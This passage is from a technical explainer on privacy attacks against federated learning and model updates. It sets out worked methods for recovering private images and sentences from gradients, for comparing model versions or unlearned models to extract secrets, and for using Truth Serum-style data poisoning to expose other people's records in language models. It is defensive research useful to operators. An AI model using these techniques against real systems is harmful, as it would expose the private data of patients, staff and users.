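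In a consortium of ten, one malicious member can contribute a total of 5 times the clipping limit in 50 rounds, so clipping alone is too weak if a backdoor would do serious harm. The trimmed mean takes little computation, but removing even one value from each end can erase what the model would learn about a rare disease from a single hospital. FLTrust is worth the extra training run if the members can assemble clean examples of every kind of data they hold. Clustering around known honest clients makes sense if the consortium can audit two or more members closely. Krum is hard to recommend when members' data differs. Before adopting any of these rules, the operator should train with and without the rule when nobody is attacking, and compare the accuracy for each member separately.

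## Reconstructing private data from shared updates

A server that compares individual updates, as Krum and FLTrust require, can also try to reconstruct the private data behind them. Whoever holds an update can sometimes recover that data because the client computed the update from it. Even another client, which sees only the combined result of a round, can sometimes do this.

### How a gradient contains its input

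Take a single unit in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and adds one more parameter called the bias, so $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $e$ be the rate at which the training error $L$ changes with $z$. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

Dividing the weight gradient, $ex$, by the bias gradient, $e$, gives the input $x$. Suppose a client trains on an image of three pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and $e$ is −0.4. The client sends (−0.08, −0.28, −0.04) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. The server divides the weight values by the bias value and recovers the original image, without needing the label or any other part of the gradient.

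A batch makes this harder because the client adds up the gradients of several examples. Suppose a second image is (0.6, 0.1, 0.5), with $e = 0.2$. It contributes (0.12, 0.02, 0.10) to the weight gradient and 0.2 to the bias gradient. The totals are now (0.04, −0.26, 0.06) and −0.2. Dividing the weight total by the bias total gives (−0.2, 1.3, −0.3), which looks like neither image.

However, a real layer has hundreds of units, and each one mixes the same images in different proportions. Many networks also use units that switch off when $z$ is negative, and an image adds nothing to the gradient of a unit that is off for it. If a unit is on for only one image in the batch, division recovers that image exactly.

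### Guessing the data and comparing gradients

When division doesn't work, an attacker who knows the model can guess the data and check the guess. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this method, known as gradient matching, to a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and searches for

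$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\; g^*\big)$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient the client sent, $y$ is the label and $d$ measures how different two gradients are. At each step the attacker computes the gradient for the current guess and adjusts the pixels to bring it closer to $g^*$. The attacker can often work out the label first, from the gradient of the last layer.

The 2019 attack worked on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended it to larger images and to ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. Their attack compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since most photos are fairly smooth. Later attacks still use the same basic search.

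Clients may also send the running averages that many image models keep of their internal signals, which help the attacker. A common setting updates each running average to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new batch's average. If a running average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the attacker can calculate that the batch's average was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. Valadi and colleagues improved their reconstructions by requiring the guessed images to match these batch averages as well as the gradient.

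### Do the image attacks work under realistic conditions?

Most demonstrations assume that a client trains for one step on a small batch and sends the exact gradient. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review with new experiments, concludes that attacks are much weaker outside these conditions. It measures the difference between original and reconstructed images with LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical images, and treats reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For a client with four small photos, the score rose from 0.02 after one local training step to 0.25 after eight.

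Their attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30 images. Reconstructions also lost details that could matter for privacy. In a reconstructed photo of a clock, the outline was visible but the time was wrong.

Reconstruction attacks also tend to work better early in training. One classifier trained for 100 rounds stopped leaking recognisable images after about 15. *CENSOR* (2025) found that most of the five attacks it tested succeeded only early on. It also notes that some clients may have only one or a few examples, so a large average batch size doesn't protect them.

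Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about gradient matching. They consider it the most practical kind of attack because it needs no extra data or changes to the model, but they find its results unsatisfactory when clients train for several steps. They also prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. This bound supports their conclusion less than it may seem to, because it limits how large the error can be without showing that the error must be large. The proof also assumes that the search has a single, well-behaved minimum.

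Du and colleagues argue that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch would produce the same gradient. For a model with 11 million parameters and 224 × 224-pixel colour photos, this happens with more than 73 photos. But the other batch might look like noise, and an attacker who knows that the data consists of photos could reject it.

Valadi and colleagues tested newer models under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch, one training step and a known label. Of five classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo dataset, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image. Adding a second image to the batch turned that reconstruction almost entirely into noise.

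They also attacked three models that locate objects in photos, and all three resisted under normal training. To find out why, they compared a small step towards the real image with ten random changes of the same size. In 88% to 97% of comparisons, at least one random change improved the match more, so the search had little to guide it towards the real image.

Small design choices can determine whether a network's shared updates reveal private images. Two versions of the classifier ResNet18 differed mainly in the order of operations inside each block, and only one leaked recognisable images. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the vulnerable designs. Their experiments used only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have learned from similar data what the images should look like.

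### Several local steps

A client that trains for several steps sends the sum of several gradients, each computed with slightly different parameters. In the one-number learner from the discussion of online poisoning, a client that starts at 0 and trains for ten steps on the value 1 ends at 0.65. A server that treats the whole change as ten identical steps estimates the client's value as 0.65. If the server accounts for each step starting where the last one ended, it can solve $x(1-0.9^{10}) = 0.65$ and recover the true value of 1.

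A neural network is too complicated for an exact solution like this, but the attacker can approximate the path. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes an attack that draws a curve between the parameters before and after local training. The attack computes the gradient for the guessed images at seven points along the curve, takes a weighted average, and adjusts both the images and the curve until the average matches the client's update. The table compares its LPIPS scores with those of Geiping and colleagues' attack, which assumes a single step.

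| Images | Local steps | Single-step attack | Path-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photos | 100 | 0.461 | 0.149 |
| Small colour photos | 250 | 0.517 | 0.248 |
| Handwritten characters | 100 | 0.365 | 0.048 |
| Handwritten characters | 250 | 0.429 | 0.061 |

If the two studies' scores are comparable, the handwritten characters are well within Du and colleagues' limit for recognisable images even after 250 steps, while the photos are not. The result shows that local training alone is not a dependable defence. The networks had only four layers and the images were at most 32 pixels wide, so the result doesn't show that large models leak after long local training.

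Attacks that solve for the images directly pose a more serious challenge to the reviews. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) borrows a method from error-correcting codes, which recover lost data from mixtures of data blocks. A decoder starts with a mixture that has only one unknown block, subtracts that block from the other mixtures, and repeats as more of them become solvable.

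Their attacker only observed an honestly trained network, yet recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from one round. This contradicts the view that large batches protect photos from a server that follows the rules. The attack needs the gradient from a single training step, so it doesn't refute the reviews' findings about longer local training. But Valadi and colleagues tested only gradient matching, and a model that resists that method may still leak data to this attack.

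### Servers that alter the model

An "honest but curious" server follows the protocol but studies what it receives. A malicious server can do more because it chooses the parameters that clients download. In the three-pixel example, the two images have total brightness 1.0 and 1.2. If the server sets a unit to switch on only when total brightness exceeds 1.1, only the second image contributes to that unit's gradient, and the server can recover that image by division.

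Du and colleagues describe three earlier attacks of this kind. Fowl and colleagues inserted a very large first layer that can separate images by properties such as brightness. Boenisch and colleagues kept the model's structure but adjusted the first fully connected layer so that each example in a batch would activate its own unit. Wen and colleagues changed the final layer so that the batch's gradient reflected only one target example.

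These attacks can work on large batches. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi let an attacker alter the model, the attacker recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred images.

Both reviews call such attacks impractical because clients can easily detect the changes. A huge extra layer would be obvious to anyone who inspected the model, but *ARES* (2026) presents an attack on large batches that leaves the architecture intact, so clients would also have to inspect the parameters. Detection also requires someone to check the model, and on a phone, the software that could do this usually comes from the company that runs the server. Members of a consortium can compare the models they receive, which would expose a server that alters only one member's model, but not one that sends everyone the same altered model.

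### Recovering text exactly

Du and colleagues considered the threat to language models limited, partly because these models train on large batches. But an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may use only a few hundred or a few thousand words per update. Text also helps the attacker because each token must come from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can test every possible token.

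Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues did this in *DAGER* (2024). A language model converts each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the vectors for all the tokens in a batch, the gradient for one set of weights in the first attention layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

where $Q$ is the output those weights produce. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors.

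In a model with a hidden dimension of three, each token's vector is an arrow in ordinary space. If the client trains on one token, every column of the gradient lies along that token's arrow. If it trains on two, the columns lie in the plane that contains both arrows. Almost no other token's arrow lies in that plane, so the attacker tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose arrows do. With three tokens, the columns generally span the whole space, so every token passes and the test reveals nothing.

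The attack then uses the next attention layer to put the tokens in order. In chatbot-style models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and keep only the extensions that pass the same test.

The table shows the share of words that the attack recovered from batches of film-review sentences.

| Model | Hidden dimension | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
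|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100% | 98% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.7% |

Recovery drops sharply once the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, so larger models can leak more text. Taking several local training steps before sharing an update barely protected the data. The attack still recovered 95% of the words after a client took 40 steps, making ten passes over 16 sentences in batches of four. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered this to 84%. The attack also recovered about 95% when clients trained a fairly large adapter instead of the full model.

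BERT was harder to attack because it reads text in both directions, so the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence and the attacker can't reconstruct the sentence word by word. With eight film-review sentences, recovery fell to 37%.

### A client that reads other clients' sentences

The attack in *DAGER* relies on a server that receives each client's update separately. Another client receives only the average, which is computed from every client's text, and the total number of tokens soon exceeds the model's hidden dimension. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a client can still recover complete sentences.

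The attacker follows the protocol and keeps the models that the server broadcasts before and after a round. With $c$ clients in the round, including the attacker, it calculates

$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{c\,G - g_a}{c-1}$$

Here $G$ is the average gradient of all the clients. As in the two-client FedAvg example, subtracting the attacker's own gradient $g_a$ leaves $R$, the average for everyone else. The attacker then repeats four steps:

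1. It finds the tokens the other clients used. Some models have separate tables for input and output tokens, and the gradient for the input table is zero in every row whose token nobody used. In one test this identified 866 of 921 tokens, with no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens. It ranks each possible next token by how well the output table's gradient fits the model's internal state at that point, and by how natural the sentence sounds to the model.
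3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced. To pass, at least three different tokens must show that the sentence is present in $R$ at about the same strength, and one of them must be near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from $R$ and starts again, until a pass finds nothing new.

Subtraction helps because sentences share tokens. Suppose the token "deal" appears in two sentences that contribute (3, 1) and (−1, 2) to its row of the gradient. The row contains their sum, (2, 3), which matches neither. If the attacker can confirm the first sentence using other tokens, they can subtract (3, 1), leaving (−1, 2), the second sentence's contribution.

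In the main test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, and every sentence the attack accepted was correct. The attack recovered no sentences without the gradient score in its second step, and 48 without the fluency score.

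These 128 sentences contained up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The paper's main result is that it recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences in the same tests, though this comparison is a little unfair to *DAGER*. That paper's attack can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so an otherwise perfect sentence counts as a failure.

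The attack takes little compute. On one data-centre GPU, it took 34 to 69 seconds for 32 short sentences and 11 to 19 minutes for 64 longer ones. From one update averaged over 128 business emails, it recovered names, phone numbers and a message about a doctor's appointment.

### Where this attack stops working

Recovery falls as the average includes more text. The table shows the results for film reviews and Pythia-160M.

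| Sentences in the average | Maximum tokens per sentence | Total tokens relative to hidden dimension | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 2.7 times | 78% |
| 512 | 8 | 5.3 times | 41–43% |
| 512 | 16 | 10.7 times | 8% |

For the middle row, recovery was about the same whether 64 clients supplied eight sentences each or four clients supplied 128 each. In a round the size of Google's earlier keyboard training, even one eight-token sentence from each of the 6,500 phones would add up to 52,000 tokens, or 68 times this model's hidden dimension. Recovery was close to zero at that scale. A few companies fine-tuning a model together are much more exposed.

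Long sentences also cause errors. With 32 email excerpts of up to 48 tokens each, the attack recovered every one. At 64 tokens, 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens this precision fell to 66.7%. The abstract's claim of 100% precision therefore doesn't hold for the longest texts, and an attacker who doesn't know the originals can't tell which accepted sentences are wrong.

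The full attack works on one family of language models, in which two parts of each layer process the input side by side instead of one after the other. Shrikanth and colleagues tried a reduced version on GPT-2, which has the more common sequential design. Across all tests, 38 of the 57 sentences the attack accepted were correct (66.7%), but in the smallest tests it recovered only four to six of 32. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered seven of 32. These results show that the more common design also leaks, but not that an attacker could read most of the text.

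The attack also requires the server to apply a plain or weighted average. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change, the attack recovered nothing. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attacker who accounted for the rescaling might still succeed. They report that recovery didn't change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, although they assume in describing the attack that each client sends the gradient from a single step.

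Clipping had no effect on the attack, which still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. The attack already estimates how strongly each sentence appears in the average, so shrinking a whole update doesn't hide its contents. Du and colleagues found that clipping gave almost no protection against image attacks either, so an operator who adopts it to limit poisoning can't rely on it to protect privacy.

Random noise stopped the attack at every level tested. But *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The test in *DAGER* checks whether a token's vector fits the gradient almost exactly, so a little noise makes it fail. TIGER instead adjusts the vectors gradually to reduce their distance from the space that the gradient defines. It still recovered over 70% of the words under noise that reduced DAGER's recovery to almost nothing.

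TIGER attacks one client's update from the server's position, so it doesn't show that a fellow client could overcome the same noise. Its results still suggest that an operator should base the amount of noise on a mathematical privacy guarantee rather than add just enough to defeat today's attacks. Secure aggregation wouldn't stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, because a fellow client needs only the average that the server broadcasts.

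### Inferring properties of a group

An attacker who doesn't need complete records may try to learn something about a client's data as a whole, such as whether many of a hospital's patients have a particular disease. In this attack, called property inference, the shared model may have nothing to do with that disease.

To infer whether a client's data has a certain property, an attacker can collect similar data, some with the property and some without, and compute the update that each batch would produce from the current shared model. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart and applies it to the client's real update. Raj P V and colleagues say that both servers and clients can carry out property inference if they have additional knowledge, such as this comparison data.

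Large batches can make this attack easier, even though they hide individual patients, because averaging reduces the random variation between records but preserves the effect of a property they all share. Suppose the property shifts one number in the gradient by 0.1 for every record, while other differences between records give that number a standard deviation of 1. In an average over 400 records, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, so the shift is twice as large as the noise. Over 10,000 records, it is ten times as large.

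The presence of a single word can also be revealing. If only one drug company in a consortium is likely to use the name of an unannounced compound, finding that name in the averaged update could expose the company's plans. Shrikanth and colleagues cite Melis, Song and colleagues' 2019 paper on unintended leakage in collaborative learning as an earlier source for reading clients' vocabulary from the rows of the gradient.

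### Estimating the risk for one system

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish data-protection authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues use the case to warn against exaggerating the danger, but their results on photos are weak evidence about a project that used tables of patient data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's successful tests included tables, so the regulator's caution looks reasonable, at least for clients that send single-step gradients.

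For text, an operator can start by comparing the number of tokens used to compute each update with the model's hidden dimension. A law firm that trains on ten clauses of 150 tokens each uses 1,500 tokens, which is about twice GPT-2's hidden dimension but well below Llama-2 7B's 4,096. A server that sees the firm's update could therefore probably recover most of the text if the firm is training the larger model. The operator should make this comparison for the client with the least data, and can set the training program to send no updates until a client has enough examples.

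For images, the operator can run published attacks on its own model. The test should use a client with one image, a single local step and the first few rounds of training, because most attacks work best under these conditions. It should include both gradient matching and an attack that solves for the images directly.

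## What successive versions of a model reveal to outsiders

Users of a model can ask it the same question before and after an update and compare the answers, even though most of them never see the update itself and so can't run a gradient inversion attack. Suppose a company reports that its 100 employees earn $50,000 on average, then hires one more person and reports an average of $50,500. Neither average reveals anyone's pay on its own, but anyone who has both can calculate that the new employee earns $100,500, because 101 × 50,500 − 100 × 50,000 = 100,500. A model is far more complicated than an average, but comparing two versions works the same way. What the model learned earlier affects both versions and largely cancels out, which leaves the effect of the new data.

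### One sentence before and after an update

Suppose a firm updates its email-completion model on staff messages, several of which mention a secret product in the words "Heron launches in March". The table shows the probability the model assigns to each word, given the words before it.

| Word | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | +0.001 |
| launches | 0.001 | 0.301 | +0.300 |
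| in | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.400 |
| March | 0.05 | 0.55 | +0.500 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the "after" column gives 0.00011 for the whole secret sentence. An everyday sentence such as "See you on Monday" might have a probability of 0.00035 in both versions, so an attacker who searched only the new model for likely sentences would find thousands of everyday sentences before the secret one. But the changes between versions add up to 1.2 for the secret sentence and about zero for the everyday one.

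Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, call this sum the differential score:

$$DS = \sum_i \left[p_{\text{after}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - p_{\text{before}}(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th word and $t_{<i}$ the words before it. Their attack builds phrases one word at a time and keeps those with the highest scores, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the new data is about.

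### Experiments from 2019 to 2022

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics added. Their attack compared the two models. Given the prompt "Turkey", it returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. A search of the updated model alone did not find it in the top 10,000 results. Less distinctive phrases were harder to recover. To get "Israel allows freedom of religion" as the top result, the attacker had to supply the first four words.

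Image classifiers leak less detail. In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the same 100 images through a classifier before and after an update and recorded how its class probabilities changed. To interpret the changes, they trained a similar classifier, made 10,000 copies, updated each with known images, and trained another network to infer the images from the changes.

When the update used a single CIFAR-10 photo, the attack identified its class 96% of the time. The attack's reconstruction of the photo had about half the error of a random photo from the same class. With 100 photos in the update, the attack identified the most common class only 29% of the time, about three times the rate of guessing, and the reconstructions were blurry. Salem and colleagues tested no larger updates, so their results are weak evidence about a service that trains on millions of interactions.

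Membership inference needs less information, because the attacker already has the record. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares the model's error on a record before and after an update. The one-number learner from the discussion of online poisoning shows why this works. It moves a tenth of the way towards each input, so its squared error on that input falls to 81% of the old value. The error on a value the learner never saw would fall by exactly that proportion only by coincidence.

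In one test on photos of clothing, the first model was trained on 1,000 photos and the update added ten. The attack was right 52% of the time with only the updated model and 79% with both versions, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the update added 320 photos, accuracy with both versions was 70%. The basic form of the attack was less accurate on three other datasets, at 58% to 68%.

An attacker who watches a series of updates can also estimate when a record entered the data. After eight updates to a CIFAR-10 model, the attack correctly identified both whether and when the model had trained on a photo in 38% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. For a hospital's model, the timing could reveal roughly when a patient fell ill.

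Leakage was worse when the new data differed sharply from the old, because the model had to change more to fit it. This is a problem for operators, who often update a model because its data has changed.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

For large language models, the risk of membership inference depends on the stage of training. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), these attacks often fail against models pretrained on web-scale text, and many apparent successes came from other differences between the test examples that were in the training data and those that were not. Fine-tuned models are much more exposed because fine-tuning uses far less data and often passes over it several times. Training only a small adapter may reduce the risk.

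Fine-tuning also makes it easy for outsiders to obtain two versions of a model, even when the developer releases only one. *JUMP* (2026) points out that when a developer adapts a published open-weight model and discloses which one it used, anyone can download the original.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes an attack that recovers planted facts word for word by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. The attacker needs both models' output probabilities but not their weights. The attack starts with a vague opening and, at each word, amplifies the difference between the two models. In one case it recovered the name of a fictional person that another language model had repeatedly made up while writing the training data. The models tested were fine-tuned on narrow content, so the result applies more directly to a company's specialist assistant than to a general chatbot trained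 on many users' feedback.

### Deleting a record can expose it

People can ask a company to delete their data, and in some places the law requires the company to comply. The strictest way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without that record. But the new model then differs from the old one mainly because that record is missing.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much deleting a person's record from a model can expose that record. It scored attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a deleted record above one the model never trained on. For a decision tree that predicted income from census data, an ordinary attack on the original model scored 0.497, no better than guessing, while an attack that compared the models before and after deletion scored 0.882. Deletion therefore increased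 the risk to the person in this case. The risk varied by model, and the comparison attack scored only 0.506 on a small neural network trained on the same data.

Recent work extends this from detecting records to extracting text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two language models, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knows the first half of each deleted text and predicts the rest by scoring each possible next word as

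$$q \propto p_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}\right)^{w}$$

where $w$ sets how strongly the difference between versions counts. Suppose a medical record begins "The patient has" and the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.5 and "lupus" 0.4. The new model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. With $w = 2$, "asthma" scores 0.5 and "lupus" scores 0.1 × 4² = 1.6, so the attacker chooses "lupus", although both models preferred "asthma".

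The table shows how often the attacker recovered the second half of a text exactly, on two standard tests of deletion.

| Model and test | New version only | Old version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

For the larger model, most of the leakage came from the old version alone. Deleting the data closes that leak to anyone who didn't save the old version or its answers, while refusing to delete it would leave the leak open to everyone. Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker half of each text and either the weights or the full output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

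Deletion can also affect people who didn't request it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the AUC for records that stayed in the training data was below 0.6, only a little better than guessing. In tests of five deletion methods on six datasets, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that deletion can make the remaining records easier to detect. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that a user who requests deletion typically has access to the model before and after it. An attacker could therefore request deletion of their own data to get two versions of the model to compare.

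### Poisoning that makes other people's records easier to detect

An attacker who can contribute training data can also make someone else's record easier to detect. For example, suppose a classifier labels a photo by a majority vote of the five most similar photos in its training data. To find out whether that data includes a certain photo of a ship, the attacker adds two copies labelled "ship", two labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck", then has the classifier label the photo. If the original is absent, the vote is three to two for "truck". If it is present, it displaces the altered copy from the five, and the vote is three to two for "ship".

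*Truth Serum* (Tramèr et al., 2022) applied this idea to neural networks by adding several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label, to the training data. The model learns the wrong label, but the correctly labelled original, if present, noticeably weakens this effect. For one photo of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% whether or not the photo was in the training data. After 16 poisoned copies were added, it was 0.4–28.5% with the photo and 0–2.4% without it.

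With eight poisoned copies of each target photo in a training set of 25,000, the attack detected 59% of the target photos that had been used for training, up from 7% without poisoning, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that hadn't. Privacy fell most for the photos that had been hardest to detect. Four poisoned copies raised their detection rate from 0.1% to 43%, so even a person with a typical record isn't safe from an attacker who targets them.

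Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of a small language model. When the attacker chose the text that came before a hidden number and added 64 poisoned passages, the median number of guesses needed to find the number fell from 9,018 to 230. An attacker who knew the preceding text but couldn't choose it gained much less, needing roughly a third to a quarter as many guesses as without poisoning.

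In another test, one of two partners supplied half the data and gave all of it the same label. This raised the detection rate for the other partner's photos from 9% to 16%, again with 0.1% false alarms. The attacker followed the training procedure and changed only its own data, so cryptography that hides each partner's data during training would not have stopped the attack.

The targeted attack assumes that the attacker has the record or something close to it, can add mislabelled examples to the training data, and can see the finished model's confidence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) considers it hard for an attacker to write to a developer's private, curated fine-tuning data. That is a fair objection for many companies, but a service that trains on its users' text or code gives its users this access by design. A chatbot that collects only ratings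 gives users less influence over the training data, because the model writes the answers they rate.

Larger models can also leak in this way. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned language models with up to 13 billion parameters leaked more planted secrets, such as credit-card numbers, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by only one or two percentage points. In these tests the attacker poisoned the model directly, which requires more access than a user has. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a case closer to user feedback, in which poisoned contributions on a chosen topic help extract proprietary data.

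Tramèr and colleagues queried only the final model, so they did not measure how much more evidence an attacker would gain by poisoning one batch and comparing the model versions from just before and just after it.

### Release schedule, batch size and outputs

Differential privacy limits this leakage directly, but an operator can also reduce it through decisions about releases.

Releasing less often gives outsiders fewer versions to compare and puts more people's data into each change. It also lets the operator train the model on other data after the sensitive data and before the release. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training on public text after the private data and released only the final model, the differential score of a planted five-word phrase fell from 3.27 to 0.26. The model had partly forgotten the phrase, so an operator who does this may also lose some of the intended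 benefit of training on the private data.

Larger batches help hide a single record, as in Jagielski and colleagues' clothing test, but they don't reliably hide a repeated phrase. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained from scratch, adding public text equal in size to the original dataset left the phrase's score at 3.04. Repetition mattered much more, raising the score from 0.23 when the phrase appeared five times to 3.04 when it appeared 50 times. Removing duplicates and limiting how much one user contributes should therefore reduce leakage as well as poisoning.

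How much an update leaks also depends on how the model is trained on the new batch. Jagielski and colleagues found that retraining on all the data usually leaked less when the batch was small, while training only on the new data leaked less when the batch was large. The batch size at which the better method changed differed between datasets, so an operator would have to test both methods.

An operator can process deletion requests in groups, although people then wait longer for their data to be deleted. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, deleting 0.2% of the records at once, rather than a single record, lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. But when they deleted the same share and added an equal number of new records, the AUC was 0.940, so grouping may protect less than the first result suggests.

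Withdrawing the old version when a new one comes out stops people from sending it new queries, but they still have any answers they saved, and an operator can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Old versions that the operator keeps for investigating poisoning should stay on internal systems with restricted access.

The last decision is how much detail to return with each answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on classifiers, hiding all but the highest probability lowered the attack's AUC only from about 0.97 to 0.95, while returning just the predicted label lowered it to about 0.55. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker who sees only whether each answer is right gains nothing from having the earlier version.

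Language models are harder to protect this way, because an attacker can estimate a word's probability by requesting the same completion many times. Even 10,000 samples from each version would barely reveal a change from 60% to 61%. But in the email example, the probability of "launches" after "Heron" rose from 0.1% to 30%, so an attacker who typed "Heron" into the new version ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing "launches" at least once. Returning text without probabilities and limiting repeated queries can therefore hide small changes, but not a phrase the model has largely memorised.

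## Protecting updates with secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, which can recover only the total. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from that total or from the finished model, so it also protects against other clients and outsiders who compare versions of the model. But secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for poison, and the methods for checking hidden updates take more computing time or require trust in a chip maker.

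### How the masks cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and the server should learn only their sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask: 13 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and −6 for B and C. In each pair, the client earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
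| A | 5 + 13 + 4 | 22 |
| B | 7 − 13 + (−6) | −12 |
| C | 9 − 4 − (−6) | 11 |

The server adds the messages and gets 22 − 12 + 11 = 21, which equals 5 + 7 + 9. Each mask cancels because one client added it and another subtracted it.

Masks this small would still reveal something about each value to the server. Real protocols have clients scale their updates and round them to whole numbers, then use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The masks are drawn uniformly at random from the whole range. If the numbers wrapped at 100, B would send 88 instead of −12, and the total of 121 would wrap to 21. Every message from 0 to 99 would then be equally likely, whatever value B held.

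*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) described an early version of this scheme, and Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the full protocol in 2017. In that protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret, and both clients use it to generate the same long list of masks, one for each parameter.

### When a phone drops out

Suppose C's battery dies before it sends its message. The server then gets 22 − 12 = 10 instead of the true total for A and B, which is 12, because the masks they share with C have not been cancelled. To prepare for this, every client beforehand splits the secret used to generate its masks into shares and gives one to each of the other clients.

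The splitting method, Shamir secret sharing, hides the secret as the height of a curve at position 0. If the secret is 7, C can choose a random line with that height at position 0, such as $y = 7 + 3x$. C gives A the height at position 1, which is 10, and B the height at position 2, which is 13. Together, A and B can draw the line and read off the 7, but neither can do this alone, because a line through one point can have any height at position 0. More complicated curves need more points, and the 2016 scheme requires shares from more than half of the clients. With enough shares, the server can work out C's masks and correct the total to 10 − 4 + 6 = 12.

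This recovery would expose a client that was only slow. If C's message of 11 arrived after the server had worked out C's masks, the server could calculate 11 + 4 − 6 = 9, C's private value. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each client therefore adds an individual mask and gives the other clients shares of it too. The others then help the server remove either a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out or its individual mask if it stayed.

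*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the protocol's five rounds of communication:

1. The clients publish the keys they need to agree on masks.
2. Each client sends the others encrypted shares of its secrets.
3. Each client sends its masked update to the server.
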